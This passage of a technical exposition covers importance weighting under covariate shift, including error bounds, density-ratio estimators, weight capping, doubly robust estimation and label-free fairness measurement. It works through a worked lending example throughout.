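Here the largest weight is divided by n, so the second moment matters more in large samples. The margin falls to 0.45, compared with 0.08 for 1,000 records without any shift. Training selects a classifier from many candidates, so for a finite list of K candidates, log(1/δ) becomes log K + log(1/δ). The bound for a weighted training objective in *Fairness under Covariate Shift* (2023) also depends on the variance and maximum of the weights.

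Cortes and colleagues also proved a lower bound, which shows that the second moment is not just a by-product of the proof. If the variance of the weights is at least B²/n, and one of the candidates is wrong about everyone, then with some fixed positive probability at least one candidate's weighted error misses its true error by:

√((E[w²] − 1) / 4n)

When the shift is large, this matches the main term of the upper bound up to constants and logarithms. It is weaker than it looks, though, because the guaranteed probability is only about 0.001 and the argument relies on the classifier that is always wrong, which no sensible training procedure would select. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 would remove the error for that classifier but would introduce a small bias for others.

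The weights have no upper limit when a normal distribution shifts its mean, so these upper bounds do not apply. For such cases Cortes and colleagues proved a guarantee that requires only a finite second moment. It holds for all the classifiers in a family at once. With k for the family's pseudo-dimension, a measure of its richness, the margin is:

2^(5/4) × √E[w²] × [(k log(2en/k) + log(4/δ)) / n]^(3/8)

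The margin shrinks roughly as n^(−3/8), more slowly than the usual n^(−1/2), where n is the number of records. Halving it takes about 6.3 times as many records instead of four times.

The slower rate results from a simplification in the proof, which Cosma Shalizi identifies in *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012). The argument leads to the expression ε√(1 − ½ log ε), which is almost proportional to ε. Cortes and colleagues replaced it with the larger but simpler ε^(3/4), which changes the exponent from 1/2 to 3/8. They noted that a more precise but less readable version converges faster. Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri worked this out in full in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions* (2013). With a finite second moment, the margin shrinks as n^(−1/2) up to logarithmic factors. If a moment higher than the second is also finite,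 as it is for normal distributions with equal spread, one of those factors disappears.

*Relative Deviation Margin Bounds* (2020) improved again on the earlier guarantees for unbounded losses, using finer measures of a family's richness. In 2023, *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation* still gave the older rate of n^(−3/8) for unbounded weights.

More recent work has refined the guarantees for particular methods. For kernel models whose weights have only a finite second moment, Feng and colleagues proved that a weighted fit with the largest weights capped attains the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors, while their guaranteed rate for the unweighted fit is slower. Jiao and colleagues derived faster rates for weighting in a space of a few learned features, provided those features retain everything relevant to the label. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained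 Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (Enabe and Provasi, 2026) proves a bound that holds simultaneously at every sample size above a minimum, so a developer can check it repeatedly as records arrive and stop once the result is good enough. This flexibility loosens the bound by a factor that grows only as √(log log n). Heavy-tailed weights remain a problem in this analysis because a few records then dominate the average.

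### Extreme points and a two-dimensional experiment

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri give an example in which a few records dominate. The source is N(0, 1), and it lies in the middle of the target, which has the same mean but a standard deviation of 10. The most extreme of n source points is only about √(2 log n) from the centre, but its weight is of order n^0.99, so it grows almost as fast as the sample size. A few such points then determine which classifier has the lowest weighted error.

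In a sample of 1,000, about one point lies more than 3.3 from the centre. The weight at that distance is about 21, compared with 0.1 at the centre. But 74% of the target lies even further out, and one point with a weight of 21 in a sample of 1,000 is far too little to represent it. A typical sample therefore underweights the outer part of the target, while a rare sample that contains a very distant point greatly overweights it.

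In a second example, both distributions have standard deviation 1, and the target mean moves further from the source mean as the sample grows. If it moves fast enough, nearly all the sampled weights are close to zero. The weighted estimates for any event and its complement are then both close to zero, although the two probabilities must sum to 1. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 prevents this contradiction, but the largest weight is usually still greater than all the others combined.

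Their experiment tested what happens to a trained classifier. Points in the plane had a positive label inside the unit circle and a negative label outside it, so covariate shift held exactly. The target was an equal mixture of two normal distributions centred at (0, 0) and (0, 2). The source was a similar mixture centred at (0, 0) and (2, 0), with a different spread. The candidate classifiers were lines tangent to the circle, and training chose the one with the lowest weighted error.

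When the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's, the error fell fairly quickly as the sample grew. When it was 0.3 times the target's, the error stayed near 50% even with 5,000 training points and varied widely across the 40 runs. (Both ratios are inverted in the paper's introduction, but the figure and the later discussion make the direction clear.) The weights were unbounded in both cases, but their second moment is finite only when the ratio is above 0.71, so it was finite at 0.75 and infinite at 0.3.

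Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri also give a guarantee for when the second moment is infinite but E[w^α] is finite for some α between 1 and 2. The margin then shrinks as n^(−(α − 1)/α), up to logarithms. For normal distributions with spread ratio r, the exponent (α − 1)/α can take any value below r². At r = 0.3 it is below 0.09, so halving the guaranteed margin would take more than 2,000 times as many records. This is only an upper bound on the error, but it is consistent with the lack of progress at 5,000 points.

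### A correction about normal distributions

Rezaei and colleagues cite this work as a reason to avoid importance weighting. They state that the error is guaranteed to be bounded in finite samples only if the target average of the weights, which is the second moment, is finite. They then incorrectly say that two normal distributions with equal covariance and slightly different means violate this condition.

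The weights have a finite second moment when both populations are normal with the same covariance and different means. With one covariate of variance 1 and a mean difference of d, the second moment is exp(d²). With several correlated covariates, mean difference vector v and common covariance matrix Σ, it is exp(vᵀΣ⁻¹v). The weights are still unbounded, because w(x) = exp(dx − d²/2) has no maximum. In Shalizi's example, d is 0.05, which makes the two curves almost indistinguishable, and very large weights occur only where both populations have almost no members. The second moment is 1.0025, so 1,000 records have an effective size of about 997.

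Importance weighting has finite-sample generalization guarantees, both for bounded weights and for unbounded weights with a finite second moment. Rezaei and colleagues say it has "no finite sample generalization guarantees" even for seemingly benign shifts, but the paper they cite for this claim proves such guarantees. These can still be too loose to help. For a family with pseudo-dimension 2, 1,000 records and δ = 0.05, the n^(−3/8) bound gives a margin of 0.55 without any shift, 0.91 at d = 1 and 4.1 at d = 2. Their practical concern that importance weighting is often brittle is therefore reasonable for large shifts or many covariates, where the second moment is finite but grows exponentially.

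### Judging whether a sample is large enough

The second moment can also exaggerate the number of records needed. Variance gives great importance to rare samples with enormous errors, while most samples may be fairly accurate. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that in many settings the necessary and sufficient sample size is roughly:

n ≈ exp(KL), where KL is the target average of log w

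The exponential of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, exp(KL), is never larger than the second moment. For the shifted normal distributions it is exp(d²/2), the square root of the second moment, so at d = 3 it is 90 instead of 8,103. The result is precise only when the standard deviation of log w under the target is small compared with its mean. At d = 3 that standard deviation is 3, so 90 could be wrong by a factor of about 20 in either direction.

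The difference between the second moment and exp(KL) can be very large with many covariates. If 100 independent yes-or-no features each shift from 50% to 30%, as steady income did in group B, the second moment is 1.16^100, or about 2.8 million, while exp(KL) is about 3,700. Chatterjee and Diaconis use a mathematically equivalent example with binomial distributions to show that choosing a sample size based on variance can result in an unnecessarily large sample.

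Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, derived minimum sample sizes from several measures of divergence, including KL divergence and the variance of the weights. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) addresses a gap between Chatterjee and Diaconis's upper and lower bounds by giving a simple condition that is necessary and sufficient for the estimate to converge. It concerns rare events, for which a small absolute error is not enough. If the true value is 0.001, an estimate of 0.002 is off by only 0.001 but is twice the true value.

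Calculating the variance or the effective sample size from the weights in the source sample can be badly misleading. In the fishermen example, 37% of samples of 1,000 contain no fishermen. All the sampled weights are then equal, so the calculated effective sample size is exactly 1,000 and the calculated variance of the weights is zero. The sample formula for effective size, (Σw)² / Σw², always lies between 1 and n, so, as Elvira and colleagues note, it cannot indicate an infinite variance.

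Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that the problem is general. For any tolerance, there is a sample size by which the estimated variance will probably have fallen below it, however different the source and target are. That sample size is about 10^303 for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem matters mainly in principle. But in their binomial example, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small from the first few draws up to a million, even when the actual error was large. They propose using the largest weight's expected share of the total instead, which did detect the problem in that example. They also construct a case where this measure fails because a single rare point accounts for about half of the target, much as the fishermen account for a tenth of the new region.

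All these checks use only source records, because importance sampling is usually used in simulation, where the target is hard to draw from. The lender can do better because it has the new applicants' covariates. The second moment equals the average weight in the target, so the lender can estimate it without labels by averaging w over the new applicants. A sample of 1,000 new applicants will include about 100 fishermen, so the average will usually be within 2 of the true value, 10.8. The estimate is less reliable for large shifts in a normal covariate. At d = 3, most of the second moment comes from values of x around 6, which only about one new applicant in 700 exceeds, compared with about one in a billion in the source.

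## How far can estimated or modified weights be trusted?

In practice, the lender does not know the true weights and has to estimate the density ratio from the covariates it has for each region. For a category such as seasonal fishermen, it can do this by counting. If there is one fisherman among its 1,000 old records and 100 among 1,000 new applications, it gets the correct weight of 100. If the old records happened to include two fishermen instead, the estimate would be 50.

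This error is harmless, because two records with weight 50 give fishermen the same 10% share as one record with weight 100. Counting therefore corrects for chance variation in the number of fishermen, which the true weights do not. But it can't make up for a lack of repayment records from fishermen. Counting also fails when applicants have continuous features, or so many features that hardly any two applicants match. The lender then needs an estimator that uses information from similar applicants, and its errors no longer cancel as fully.

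### How the estimators work

The most direct approach is to estimate the two densities separately and divide one by the other. *Kernel mean matching enhances risk estimation under spatial distribution shifts* describes doing this with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on each sampled point and adds up the bumps. A simpler version fits a normal distribution to each sample.

Kernel mean matching avoids estimating either density. It looks for weights that make the old applicants resemble the new ones on average. Matching average income alone would not be enough, since many different weightings do that, so the method matches the averages of a very large set of features Φ(x), which can include squares, products and more complex functions of the covariates. With n old applicants xᵢ and m new applicants x′ⱼ, Lam, Li and Prusty (2020), in *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate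 Shift*, write the problem as minimising:

‖(1/n) Σ ŵᵢ Φ(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ Φ(x′ⱼ)‖², with 0 ≤ ŵᵢ ≤ B

Nobody has to compute the features themselves. Multiplying out the square leaves only values of a kernel K, which measures how similar two applicants are:

(1/n²) Σᵢ Σₖ ŵᵢ ŵₖ K(xᵢ, xₖ) − (2/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ ŵᵢ K(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)

The first sum limits the total weight on old applicants who resemble each other, and the second raises the weight of old applicants who resemble many new ones. Standard software can solve this quadratic programme. Users normally add a constraint that keeps the average weight close to 1.

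Two other methods fit the ratio directly as a function of the covariates. The Kullback–Leibler Importance Estimation Procedure (KLIEP) models it as ŵ(x) = Σ αₗ φₗ(x), where the φₗ are fixed functions, such as bell-shaped bumps, and the αₗ are non-negative. If ŵ is correct, then p × ŵ equals q. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and p × ŵ is a constant minus the target average of log ŵ, so KLIEP maximises:

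(1/m) Σ log ŵ(x′ⱼ), subject to (1/n) Σ ŵ(xᵢ) = 1

Without the constraint, making every weight larger could increase the objective indefinitely. *Understanding covariate shift in model performance* uses KLIEP to weight the training examples of a logistic regression.

Least-Squares Importance Fitting (LSIF) minimises the source average of (ŵ − w)². The true w is unknown, but since p × w = q, expanding the square gives two averages that the lender can calculate and a constant that it can ignore:

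(1/n) Σ ŵ(xᵢ)² − (2/m) Σ ŵ(x′ⱼ)

The remaining approach turns the problem into classification. The lender combines equally large samples from the two regions and trains a classifier to predict which region each applicant comes from. If π(x) is the estimated probability that an applicant with covariates x comes from the new region, the weight is:

ŵ(x) = π(x) / (1 − π(x))

If the samples differ in size, this needs to be multiplied by n/m. Any classifier that gives good probabilities will do. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, which covers clinical prediction models, cites work that uses penalised logistic regression and random forests.

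### Errors where source records are scarce

The weight is the target density divided by the source density, so a small absolute error in the source density can change the weight greatly where that density is low. Suppose a covariate has a standard normal distribution in the source and the lender underestimates its standard deviation by 5%, a typical error with 200 records. Even if the lender knows the target density exactly, the estimated weight is 5% too low at the centre, 18% too high at two standard deviations and 125% too high at four.

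A classifier has the same problem when π(x) is close to 1. For fishermen the correct π(x) is 0.990, which gives a weight of 100. An estimate of 0.980 gives a weight of 49, and one of 0.995 gives 199. For everyone else the correct π(x) is 0.474, and an error of 0.01 changes the weight by only about 4%. LSIF's objective averages squared errors over the source, so an error that affects very few source applicants adds little to it unless the error is very large.

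Lam and colleagues write that when new applicants are concentrated where old ones are rare, most weights tend to shrink towards zero and a few become huge. This would partly happen with the true weights too, as the previous section showed, so the lender can't tell from a large estimated weight alone whether it is wrong. Kimura and Hino report that ratio estimates become much less accurate when the two distributions are far apart. One method they review, telescoping density ratio estimation, builds a chain of intermediate datasets and multiplies the ratios between neighbours. With an intermediate population containing 1% fishermen, for example, the weight of 100 becomes the product of two ratios of 10. Each ratio is easier to estimate, but the lender still has no more repayment records from fishermen in the old region.

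More covariates make the ratio harder to estimate because applicants become sparse in the larger space. In the analysis by Jiao and colleagues, estimating the ratio from m applicants with p covariates adds a term of order m^(−β/(2β + p)) to the bound on excess target loss, ignoring logarithms, where β describes the smoothness of the ratio's logarithm. For β = 2, this term shrinks as m^(−1/3) with two covariates and as m^(−1/12) with 20. Halving it takes 8 times as many applicants in the first case and about 4,100 times as many in the second.

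### Capping

Developers often replace the weights with less extreme ones. If u is the replacement, the estimated loss changes on average by E[(u − w)ℓ], which is the bias. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bias is at most E|u − w|, while the variance depends mainly on E[u²]. Cortes and colleagues therefore propose choosing u from some family by minimising:

E|w − u| + γ √E[u²]

The setting γ determines how much variance matters relative to bias.

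Capping, also called clipping or truncation, replaces each weight w with u = min(w, c). In the fishermen example, a cap of 20 reduces the second moment of the weights from 10.8 to 1.2, but fishermen then contribute 2 percentage points to the weighted average instead of 10. If the classifier is wrong about half of them, the estimated error is on average 0.04 too low.

In Cortes and colleagues' two-dimensional experiment, the source standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's. Capping had no effect until they capped the largest 1% of weights, and then it made the results worse. They used the true weights, so the points with the largest weights really were much more common in the target. They expect capping to be more useful when large weights come from estimation error. This could happen, for example, if a poor classifier assigned a weight of 50 to an ordinary applicant.

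Capping correct weights can still help in a small sample. With 1,000 records and a classifier that misclassifies half the fishermen, the estimate of their contribution to the weighted error has a root-mean-square error of about 0.071 with the true weights and 0.042 with the cap of 20. With 10,000 records, the figures are 0.022 and 0.040, so the cap makes the estimate worse. The best cap therefore rises with the sample size.

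*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* uses a rising cap to estimate weights that have no upper limit. The method starts with the relative ratio, which compares the target with a mixture of the two populations:

φ = q / [(1 − α)p + αq]

This never exceeds 1/α, which makes it easier to estimate than w. Some methods use φ itself as the weight and accept the resulting bias. The 2026 method instead caps the estimate of φ and converts it back:

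w = (1 − α)φ / (1 − αφ)

The method needs the cap because converting φ to a weight magnifies errors in φ. With α = 1/2, a true weight of 100 corresponds to φ = 1.98, but an estimate of φ = 1.96 converts to a weight of only 49.

With n unlabelled applicants from each region, the bound on the error in the weights shrinks as n^(−(1 − 4/m) × ι/(2ι + 1)). Here the weights have a finite m-th moment, E[w^m], and ι (at least 1/2) describes the smoothness of φ. The theorem requires m > 2, but its bound shrinks only when m > 4.

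If all moments are finite, a regression with these estimated weights can learn almost as fast as one with the true weights, provided the number of unlabelled applicants from each region is at least the number of labelled records raised to the power 1 + 1/(2ι). Ignoring constants, 1,000 labelled records require a million unlabelled applicants from each region if ι = 1/2, and about 32,000 if ι = 1. These results are purely theoretical, and they assume squared-error loss and a true regression function that belongs to the kernel's family.

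### Averages, powers and normalising

Cortes and colleagues sorted the records by weight, divided them into quantiles and gave each record the average weight of its quantile. This is ordinary importance weighting when each quantile holds one record, and unweighted training when there is only one quantile. In the same experiment, training converged faster with the averaged weights than with the true ones.

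Averaging the weights within each quantile preserves the quantile's total weight, which capping does not. Averaging causes bias when the loss varies with the weight inside a quantile. For example, if the top quantile contains 1% of the old applicants, only a tenth of its members are fishermen, and everyone in it gets a weight of about 10.8. About 90% of the quantile's weight then goes to people who are not fishermen.

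Another option is to raise the weights to a power:

u = w^λ, with λ between 0 and 1

Setting λ = 0 gives unweighted training and λ = 1 gives full weighting. If the source is N(0, 1) and the target is N(d, 1), weighting by w^λ is equivalent to weighting for a target centred at λd. For d = 2, reducing λ from 1 to 1/2 raises the effective size of 1,000 records from 18 to 368, but the model is then fitted to a population only halfway to the real target. Zhang and colleagues show that, for linear models, this can cause lasting bias only if the model is misspecified, as with unweighted training.

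Normalising divides the weighted loss by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Normalising the weights keeps the estimate between 0 and 1 when the loss is between 0 and 1. It also introduces a small bias, because the denominator varies from sample to sample. Cortes and colleagues prove that normalised and unnormalised weights are close with high probability if the weights' second moment is finite and the sample is large. Normalising does little for training, however, because it divides every candidate's weighted loss by the same number. Without a regularisation penalty, the same classifier still has the lowest loss.

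### Weighting only the residuals

The lender can also reduce its dependence on the weights by using an outcome model ĝ(x), an estimate of the probability of repayment fitted on the old records. To estimate the repayment rate in the new region, Lam and colleagues average the model's predictions there and add a weighted correction for its errors on the old records:

(1/m) Σ ĝ(x′ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ ŵ(xᵢ) × [yᵢ − ĝ(xᵢ)]

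A large weight now multiplies the residual (the outcome minus the prediction), which is usually smaller than the outcome itself. Suppose the model gives fishermen a repayment probability of 0.8, and the only fisherman in 1,000 records repaid. That record, with a weight of 100, adds 100 × 0.2/1,000 = 0.02 to the estimate instead of 0.10.

With the true weights, and an outcome model fitted on separate records, the estimate is unbiased even if the model is poor. With estimated weights that are also independent of these records, the bias is:

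E[(ŵ − w) × (g − ĝ)]

where g is the true repayment probability. The bias is therefore zero if either the weights or the outcome model is correct, and small if both are nearly so. The reduction in variance has a limit, because repayment is either 0 or 1 and even a perfect model leaves residuals. If fishermen repay with probability 0.8, a perfect model cuts the average squared value that the weights multiply from 0.8 to 0.16. At a probability of 0.5 it cuts it only from 0.5 to 0.25.

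Lam and colleagues combined kernel mean matching with an outcome model. They proved that the combination has a faster rate than the best known one for kernel mean matching alone when the true function lies outside the kernel's family. For one intermediate level of smoothness, the error falls as n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/4), where n is the size of the smaller sample. The proof assumes bounded weights. In simulations with ten covariates, the gains were small. With 50 source and 500 target points, the mean squared error was 0.913 for the combination, 0.949 for kernel mean matching and 0.997 for the outcome model. With 500 of each, kernel mean matching was slightly better than the combination, at 0.929 against 0.934. Applying the combination to the training loss gave the lowest test error in five of six comparisons on a breast cancer dataset.

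### Weighting in fewer dimensions

Many covariates may differ between the regions without affecting repayment. Jiao and colleagues therefore train a network to compress the covariates into a few features R(x), estimate the ratio for those features with a source-versus-target classifier, and train the weighted predictor on them. The new weight is the average of the original weights among source applicants with the same features:

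w_R(u) = E[w | R(x) = u]

For a fixed predictor that uses only these features, the variance of the weighted loss falls by E[ℓ² × Var(w | R(x))] per record. This reduction is separate from the benefit of estimating the ratio in fewer dimensions. In one of the paper's examples, each irrelevant covariate with a shift of size τ multiplies the leading term of the excess loss under ordinary weighting by 1 + τ²/3. Ten such covariates with τ = 0.9 would multiply that term by about 11 but would not affect the new method's leading term.

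The new weights introduce no bias if the representation is sufficient, meaning that the original covariates add no information about the label once R(x) is known. Suppose the representation merges fishermen with farm workers into a group of seasonal workers, who make up 2% of the old region and 15% of the new one. The weight falls from 100 to 7.5. The new weight is valid if fishermen and farm workers repay equally often. If they do not, the merged group's repayment rate differs between the regions because its composition differs, even though covariate shift holds for the original covariates.

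The convergence rates depend on the number of learned features instead of the number of original covariates, but they require the learned representation to be exactly sufficient and the weights to have an upper limit and a positive lower limit. A more general bound allows for an imperfect representation and includes the resulting error.

Jiao and colleagues tested four variants on six datasets, and weighting in the learned space had the highest average accuracy on all six. On the two-moons data, its accuracy was 91.1%, compared with 81.6% for weights from the original space applied to the same learned features, 84.8% without weights, and 71.7% for weighting without a learned representation. On a breast cancer dataset, the four variants ranged only from 89.1% to 92.2%. Jiao and colleagues raised the weights to a power in their experiments, so they did not test the unmodified weights that the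 theory covers.

The new method's results were weaker on Office-Caltech, an image dataset, when the networks had already been trained on the large ImageNet collection. Unweighted training scored 95.8%, 87.5% and 100% on three of the four target domains, compared with 85.9%, 76.9% and 83.4% for the new method. On the fourth, the new method led, 100% to 91.5%. The image domains may not satisfy covariate shift, so these figures are better evidence of the method's practical usefulness than of whether the theory holds.

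### Tuning without target labels

All these methods except normalising have a setting to choose, such as the cap, the number of quantiles, the power or the number of learned features. The best setting is the one that gives the lowest error in the target, but the lender can't measure that error because it has no target labels. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) cites a study by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz of a related problem, generalising to unseen populations. They found that carefully tuned ordinary training matched most of the specialised algorithms, and argued that an algorithm is incomplete without a method for choosing its settings.

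The usual method is cross-validation. The lender divides its old records into, say, five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth and repeats until it has tested on every part. This finds good settings for the old region. Importance-weighted cross-validation, which Masashi Sugiyama and colleagues proposed in 2007, weights the test losses instead:

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) × ℓ(h₋ᵢ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here h₋ᵢ is the classifier trained without the part that contains record i. Kimura and Hino show that if each part is a single record, this is an unbiased estimate of the target error of a classifier trained on n − 1 records.

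The estimate has the same variance problem as weighted training. Suppose 1,000 records include one fisherman. Only one of the five parts then contains the fisherman, and the classifier tested on that part has trained on no fishermen. Getting that one person right or wrong changes the estimated error by 0.10, which can easily outweigh real differences between settings. Estimated weights add their own variance, as Kouw and Loog point out in *On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2016). According to Kimura and Hino, Kouw and Loog's experiments with various weight estimators consistently underestimated the target error.

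Kouw, Krijthe and Loog (2019), in *Robust Importance-Weighted Cross-Validation under Sample Selection Bias*, reduce the variance with a control variate, a quantity that is correlated with the estimate and has a known average. They use the weights themselves, which always average 1 in the source:

(1/n) Σ [wᵢℓᵢ − b × (wᵢ − 1)], where b = Cov(wℓ, w) / Var(w)

If the records include two fishermen instead of one, the sampled weights average about 1.1, and the weighted loss is probably too high too. The second term subtracts the expected excess. With the best b, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the weights and the weighted losses. Estimating b from the same records adds a bias of order 1/n. Since b differs between candidates, the correction can change which candidate has the lowest estimated loss.

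Kouw and colleagues tested this correction to weighted cross-validation by using it to choose the regularisation strength of a linear classifier on 100,000 simulated datasets, each with 50 source points. Averaged over the datasets, the correction made almost no difference. In the 10% with the most variable weights, ordinary weighted cross-validation chose clearly worse settings, while the corrected version did not deteriorate. On weather data for predicting high-ozone days, the corrected version did better both overall and in the worst 10%. In their theoretical example, however, its variance still grows without bound as the source becomes narrower, though more slowly than without the correction.

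The weight estimators also need tuning. Kouw and colleagues note that some avoid large weights by design, but only with a suitable kernel width, and choosing the width would itself require cross-validation. This is less of an obstacle for KLIEP, because its objective needs no labels and the lender can evaluate it on held-out applicants. Zhang and colleagues chose KLIEP's kernel width this way. But the width that estimates the ratio best does not necessarily produce the best classifier.

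Zhang and colleagues avoid choosing a single power λ by averaging linear regressions fitted with 11 values of λ from 0 to 1. Their criterion for the average combines its squared distance from the fully weighted fit, measured on the target covariates, with a penalty for variance. It requires no target labels or cross-validation. The theory assumes squared-error loss, a fixed number of covariates, bounded weights and a sufficiently accurate estimate of the ratio.

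They tested the method on US birth records, using small labelled samples from 2016 to predict birth weight in 2024. They estimated the importance weights with KLIEP from 1,000 unlabelled records from 2024 and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. The table shows how much, on average, each method's squared error exceeded that of the best method in the same repetition, in hundredths of a squared kilogram.

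| Method | 50 labelled records | 200 labelled records |
|---|---|---|
| Average over powers, larger penalty | 1.03 | 0.051 |
| One power, chosen by weighted cross-validation | 1.10 | 0.070 |
| No weights | 1.12 | 0.088 |
| Full weights, capped at the 90th percentile | 1.42 | 0.097 |
| Full weights | 1.42 | 0.099 |

Full weighting did worse than no weighting at both sample sizes, and capping the weights hardly helped. Despite its variance, weighted cross-validation did better than both full weighting and no weighting. The differences are small in absolute terms, about 0.004 squared kilograms between the best and worst methods with 50 records.

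Larger shifts may be harder for the averaging method. In simulations with a correctly specified model, where the unweighted fit is best, the method gave that fit less of the total weight when the shift was larger, though the gap narrowed as the number of labelled records grew. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because the method's criterion uses the fully weighted fit as a reference point, and that fit becomes less stable under larger shifts.

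## Can fairness in the target population be measured without target labels?

The lender cannot count true positives in the new region, because nobody there has repaid or defaulted yet. *Fairness under Covariate Shift* notes that nobody can even evaluate equalized odds without labels, and Rezaei and colleagues write that no sample-based constraint is available for true and false positive rates on target data. Both are right that the lender cannot count these rates without target labels, but it may be able to find them another way.

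Under covariate shift and the support condition, the rates are identified, meaning that the lender could determine them exactly if it had unlimited old records and unlimited new applications. With the limited data it has, the missing labels make equal opportunity hard to estimate, sometimes very hard.

### Which criteria need labels

Demographic parity can be measured without labels. With 1,000 new applicants from each group, the lender can estimate the gap of 0.20 in acceptance rates with a standard error of about 0.02. *Fairness under Covariate Shift* lists an adversarial training method, LAFTR, that needs labels to pursue equal opportunity and equalized odds but not demographic parity.

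To see what the missing labels hide, let c be a group's acceptance rate, k₁ the repayment rate among those accepted, and k₀ the rate at which those refused would have repaid. Then:

true positive rate = c k₁ / [c k₁ + (1 − c) k₀]

For group B in the new region, the lender observes c = 0.3 but neither k₁ nor k₀. Without an assumption connecting the regions, the true positive rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1. It would be 0 if nobody the lender accepted would repay, and 1 if nobody it refused would repay. Assuming covariate shift provides this connection and lets the lender work out k₁ and k₀.

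### Two formulas for the true positive rate

Let g(x, a) be the probability of repayment, P(y = 1 | x, a), which is the same in both regions, and let ŷ(x, a) be the classifier's decision. By definition, the target true positive rate in group a is:

q(ŷ = 1, y = 1 | a) / q(y = 1 | a)

The classifier's decision depends only on x and a, so the numerator is the sum over x of q(x | a) × ŷ(x, a) × q(y = 1 | x, a). Covariate shift allows the lender to replace the last factor with g(x, a). Doing the same in the denominator gives:

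Σ q(x | a) ŷ(x, a) g(x, a) / Σ q(x | a) g(x, a)

A group's true positive rate in the target population is the average of the decision times the repayment probability g, divided by the average of g, with both averages taken over the group's target applicants. The lender can learn q(x | a) from the new applications and g from the old records. The support condition ensures that the old records determine g for every type of applicant in the new region. For the false positive rate, 1 − g replaces g.

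A second formula uses the old labels directly. Multiplying and dividing each term by p(x | a) turns the target averages into weighted source averages. Since g is the average of y among source applicants with the same covariates, y can take its place:

E[w ŷ y | a] / E[w y | a]

Here E is the source average and w(x, a) is the usual importance weight. If group B makes up a larger share of applicants in the new region, all its weights are larger by the same factor, and that factor cancels.

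*Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues, 2024) proves both formulas for sensitivity, the medical name for the true positive rate. The proof is for a whole population, but the argument works equally well within a group. The paper's version combines several source studies and requires only that each type of target case can occur in at least one of them. A lender with records from five old regions would therefore need to have served fishermen in only one. The classifier need not be good either, since *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) shows that target performance is identifiable even for misspecified prediction models.

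In group B's target population, 30% have a steady income and repay with probability 0.8, and 70% do not and repay with probability 0.2. The classifier accepts only those with a steady income, so the first formula gives:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24/0.38 = 0.63

For the second formula, the lender takes the 500 repayers among 1,000 old group B records. The classifier accepts 400 of them, each with weight 0.6, and refuses 100, each with weight 1.4:

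(400 × 0.6) / (400 × 0.6 + 100 × 1.4) = 240/380 = 0.63

Both match the true rate, although the lender has used no labels from the new region and still doesn't know which applicants there would repay.

The lender should not guess individual labels, because doing so would hide the gap of 0.17. Suppose it marked every new applicant with a repayment probability above 0.5 as a repayer and everyone else as a defaulter. The classifier accepts exactly the people marked as repayers, so its true positive rate would appear to be 1 in both groups. The formula avoids this error by counting each refused applicant as 0.2 of a repayer.

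### Three estimators

In practice the lender has to estimate g, the weights or both. The outcome-model estimator uses only new applicants in the group, with ĝ fitted on the old records:

Σ ŷⱼ ĝⱼ / Σ ĝⱼ

This method requires ĝ to be right on average among the new applicants who are accepted and among those who are refused, since only k₁ and k₀ matter. It uses no weights, so no single record can dominate through its weight. But if the old records include only one fisherman, the estimate for fishermen depends on that person or on the model's assumptions about how similar fishermen are to other applicants.

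The outcome model also has to be right within each group. Suppose group B applicants without a steady income repay with probability 0.3 instead of 0.2. A model that ignores the group attribute would predict 0.25 for such applicants in both groups. This model is correct on average over the old region, but in the new region the lender would estimate a gap of 0.18 when the true gap is 0.27, underestimating the unfairness by about a third.

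The weighted-label estimator uses only old records from the group:

Σ ŵᵢ ŷᵢ yᵢ / Σ ŵᵢ yᵢ

This estimator doesn't require an outcome model, but its weights must be accurate. *Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance* (2022) warns that the estimator can perform poorly when the density ratio model fits badly. Even correct weights can make it highly variable, for reasons the next section examines.

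The doubly robust estimator starts from the outcome model and uses weighted labels to correct its errors. With m new applicants and n old records in the group, it estimates the numerator as:

(1/m) Σ ŷⱼ ĝⱼ + (1/n) Σ ŵᵢ ŷᵢ (yᵢ − ĝᵢ)

and the denominator as:

(1/m) Σ ĝⱼ + (1/n) Σ ŵᵢ (yᵢ − ĝᵢ)

This is the residual correction that Lam and colleagues used for averages, applied twice. The scale of the weights no longer cancels, so the weights should average 1 over the old records within each group.

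Steingrimsson and colleagues prove that the doubly robust estimate approaches the true rate as the data grow if either the outcome model or the weights approach their true values. The table shows what each estimator would give for group B with unlimited data. The wrong outcome model predicts 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, as an over-regularised model might, and the wrong weights all equal 1. The true rate is 0.63.

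| What is wrong | Outcome model | Weighted labels | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Outcome model | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Weights | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

### What double robustness protects against

The good result in the last row is partly luck. The numerator is 0.26 instead of 0.24 and the denominator 0.42 instead of 0.38, and the two errors mostly cancel. If the lender fits both models on separate data, the average error in the numerator is:

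E[(ŵ − w) × ŷ × (g − ĝ) | a]

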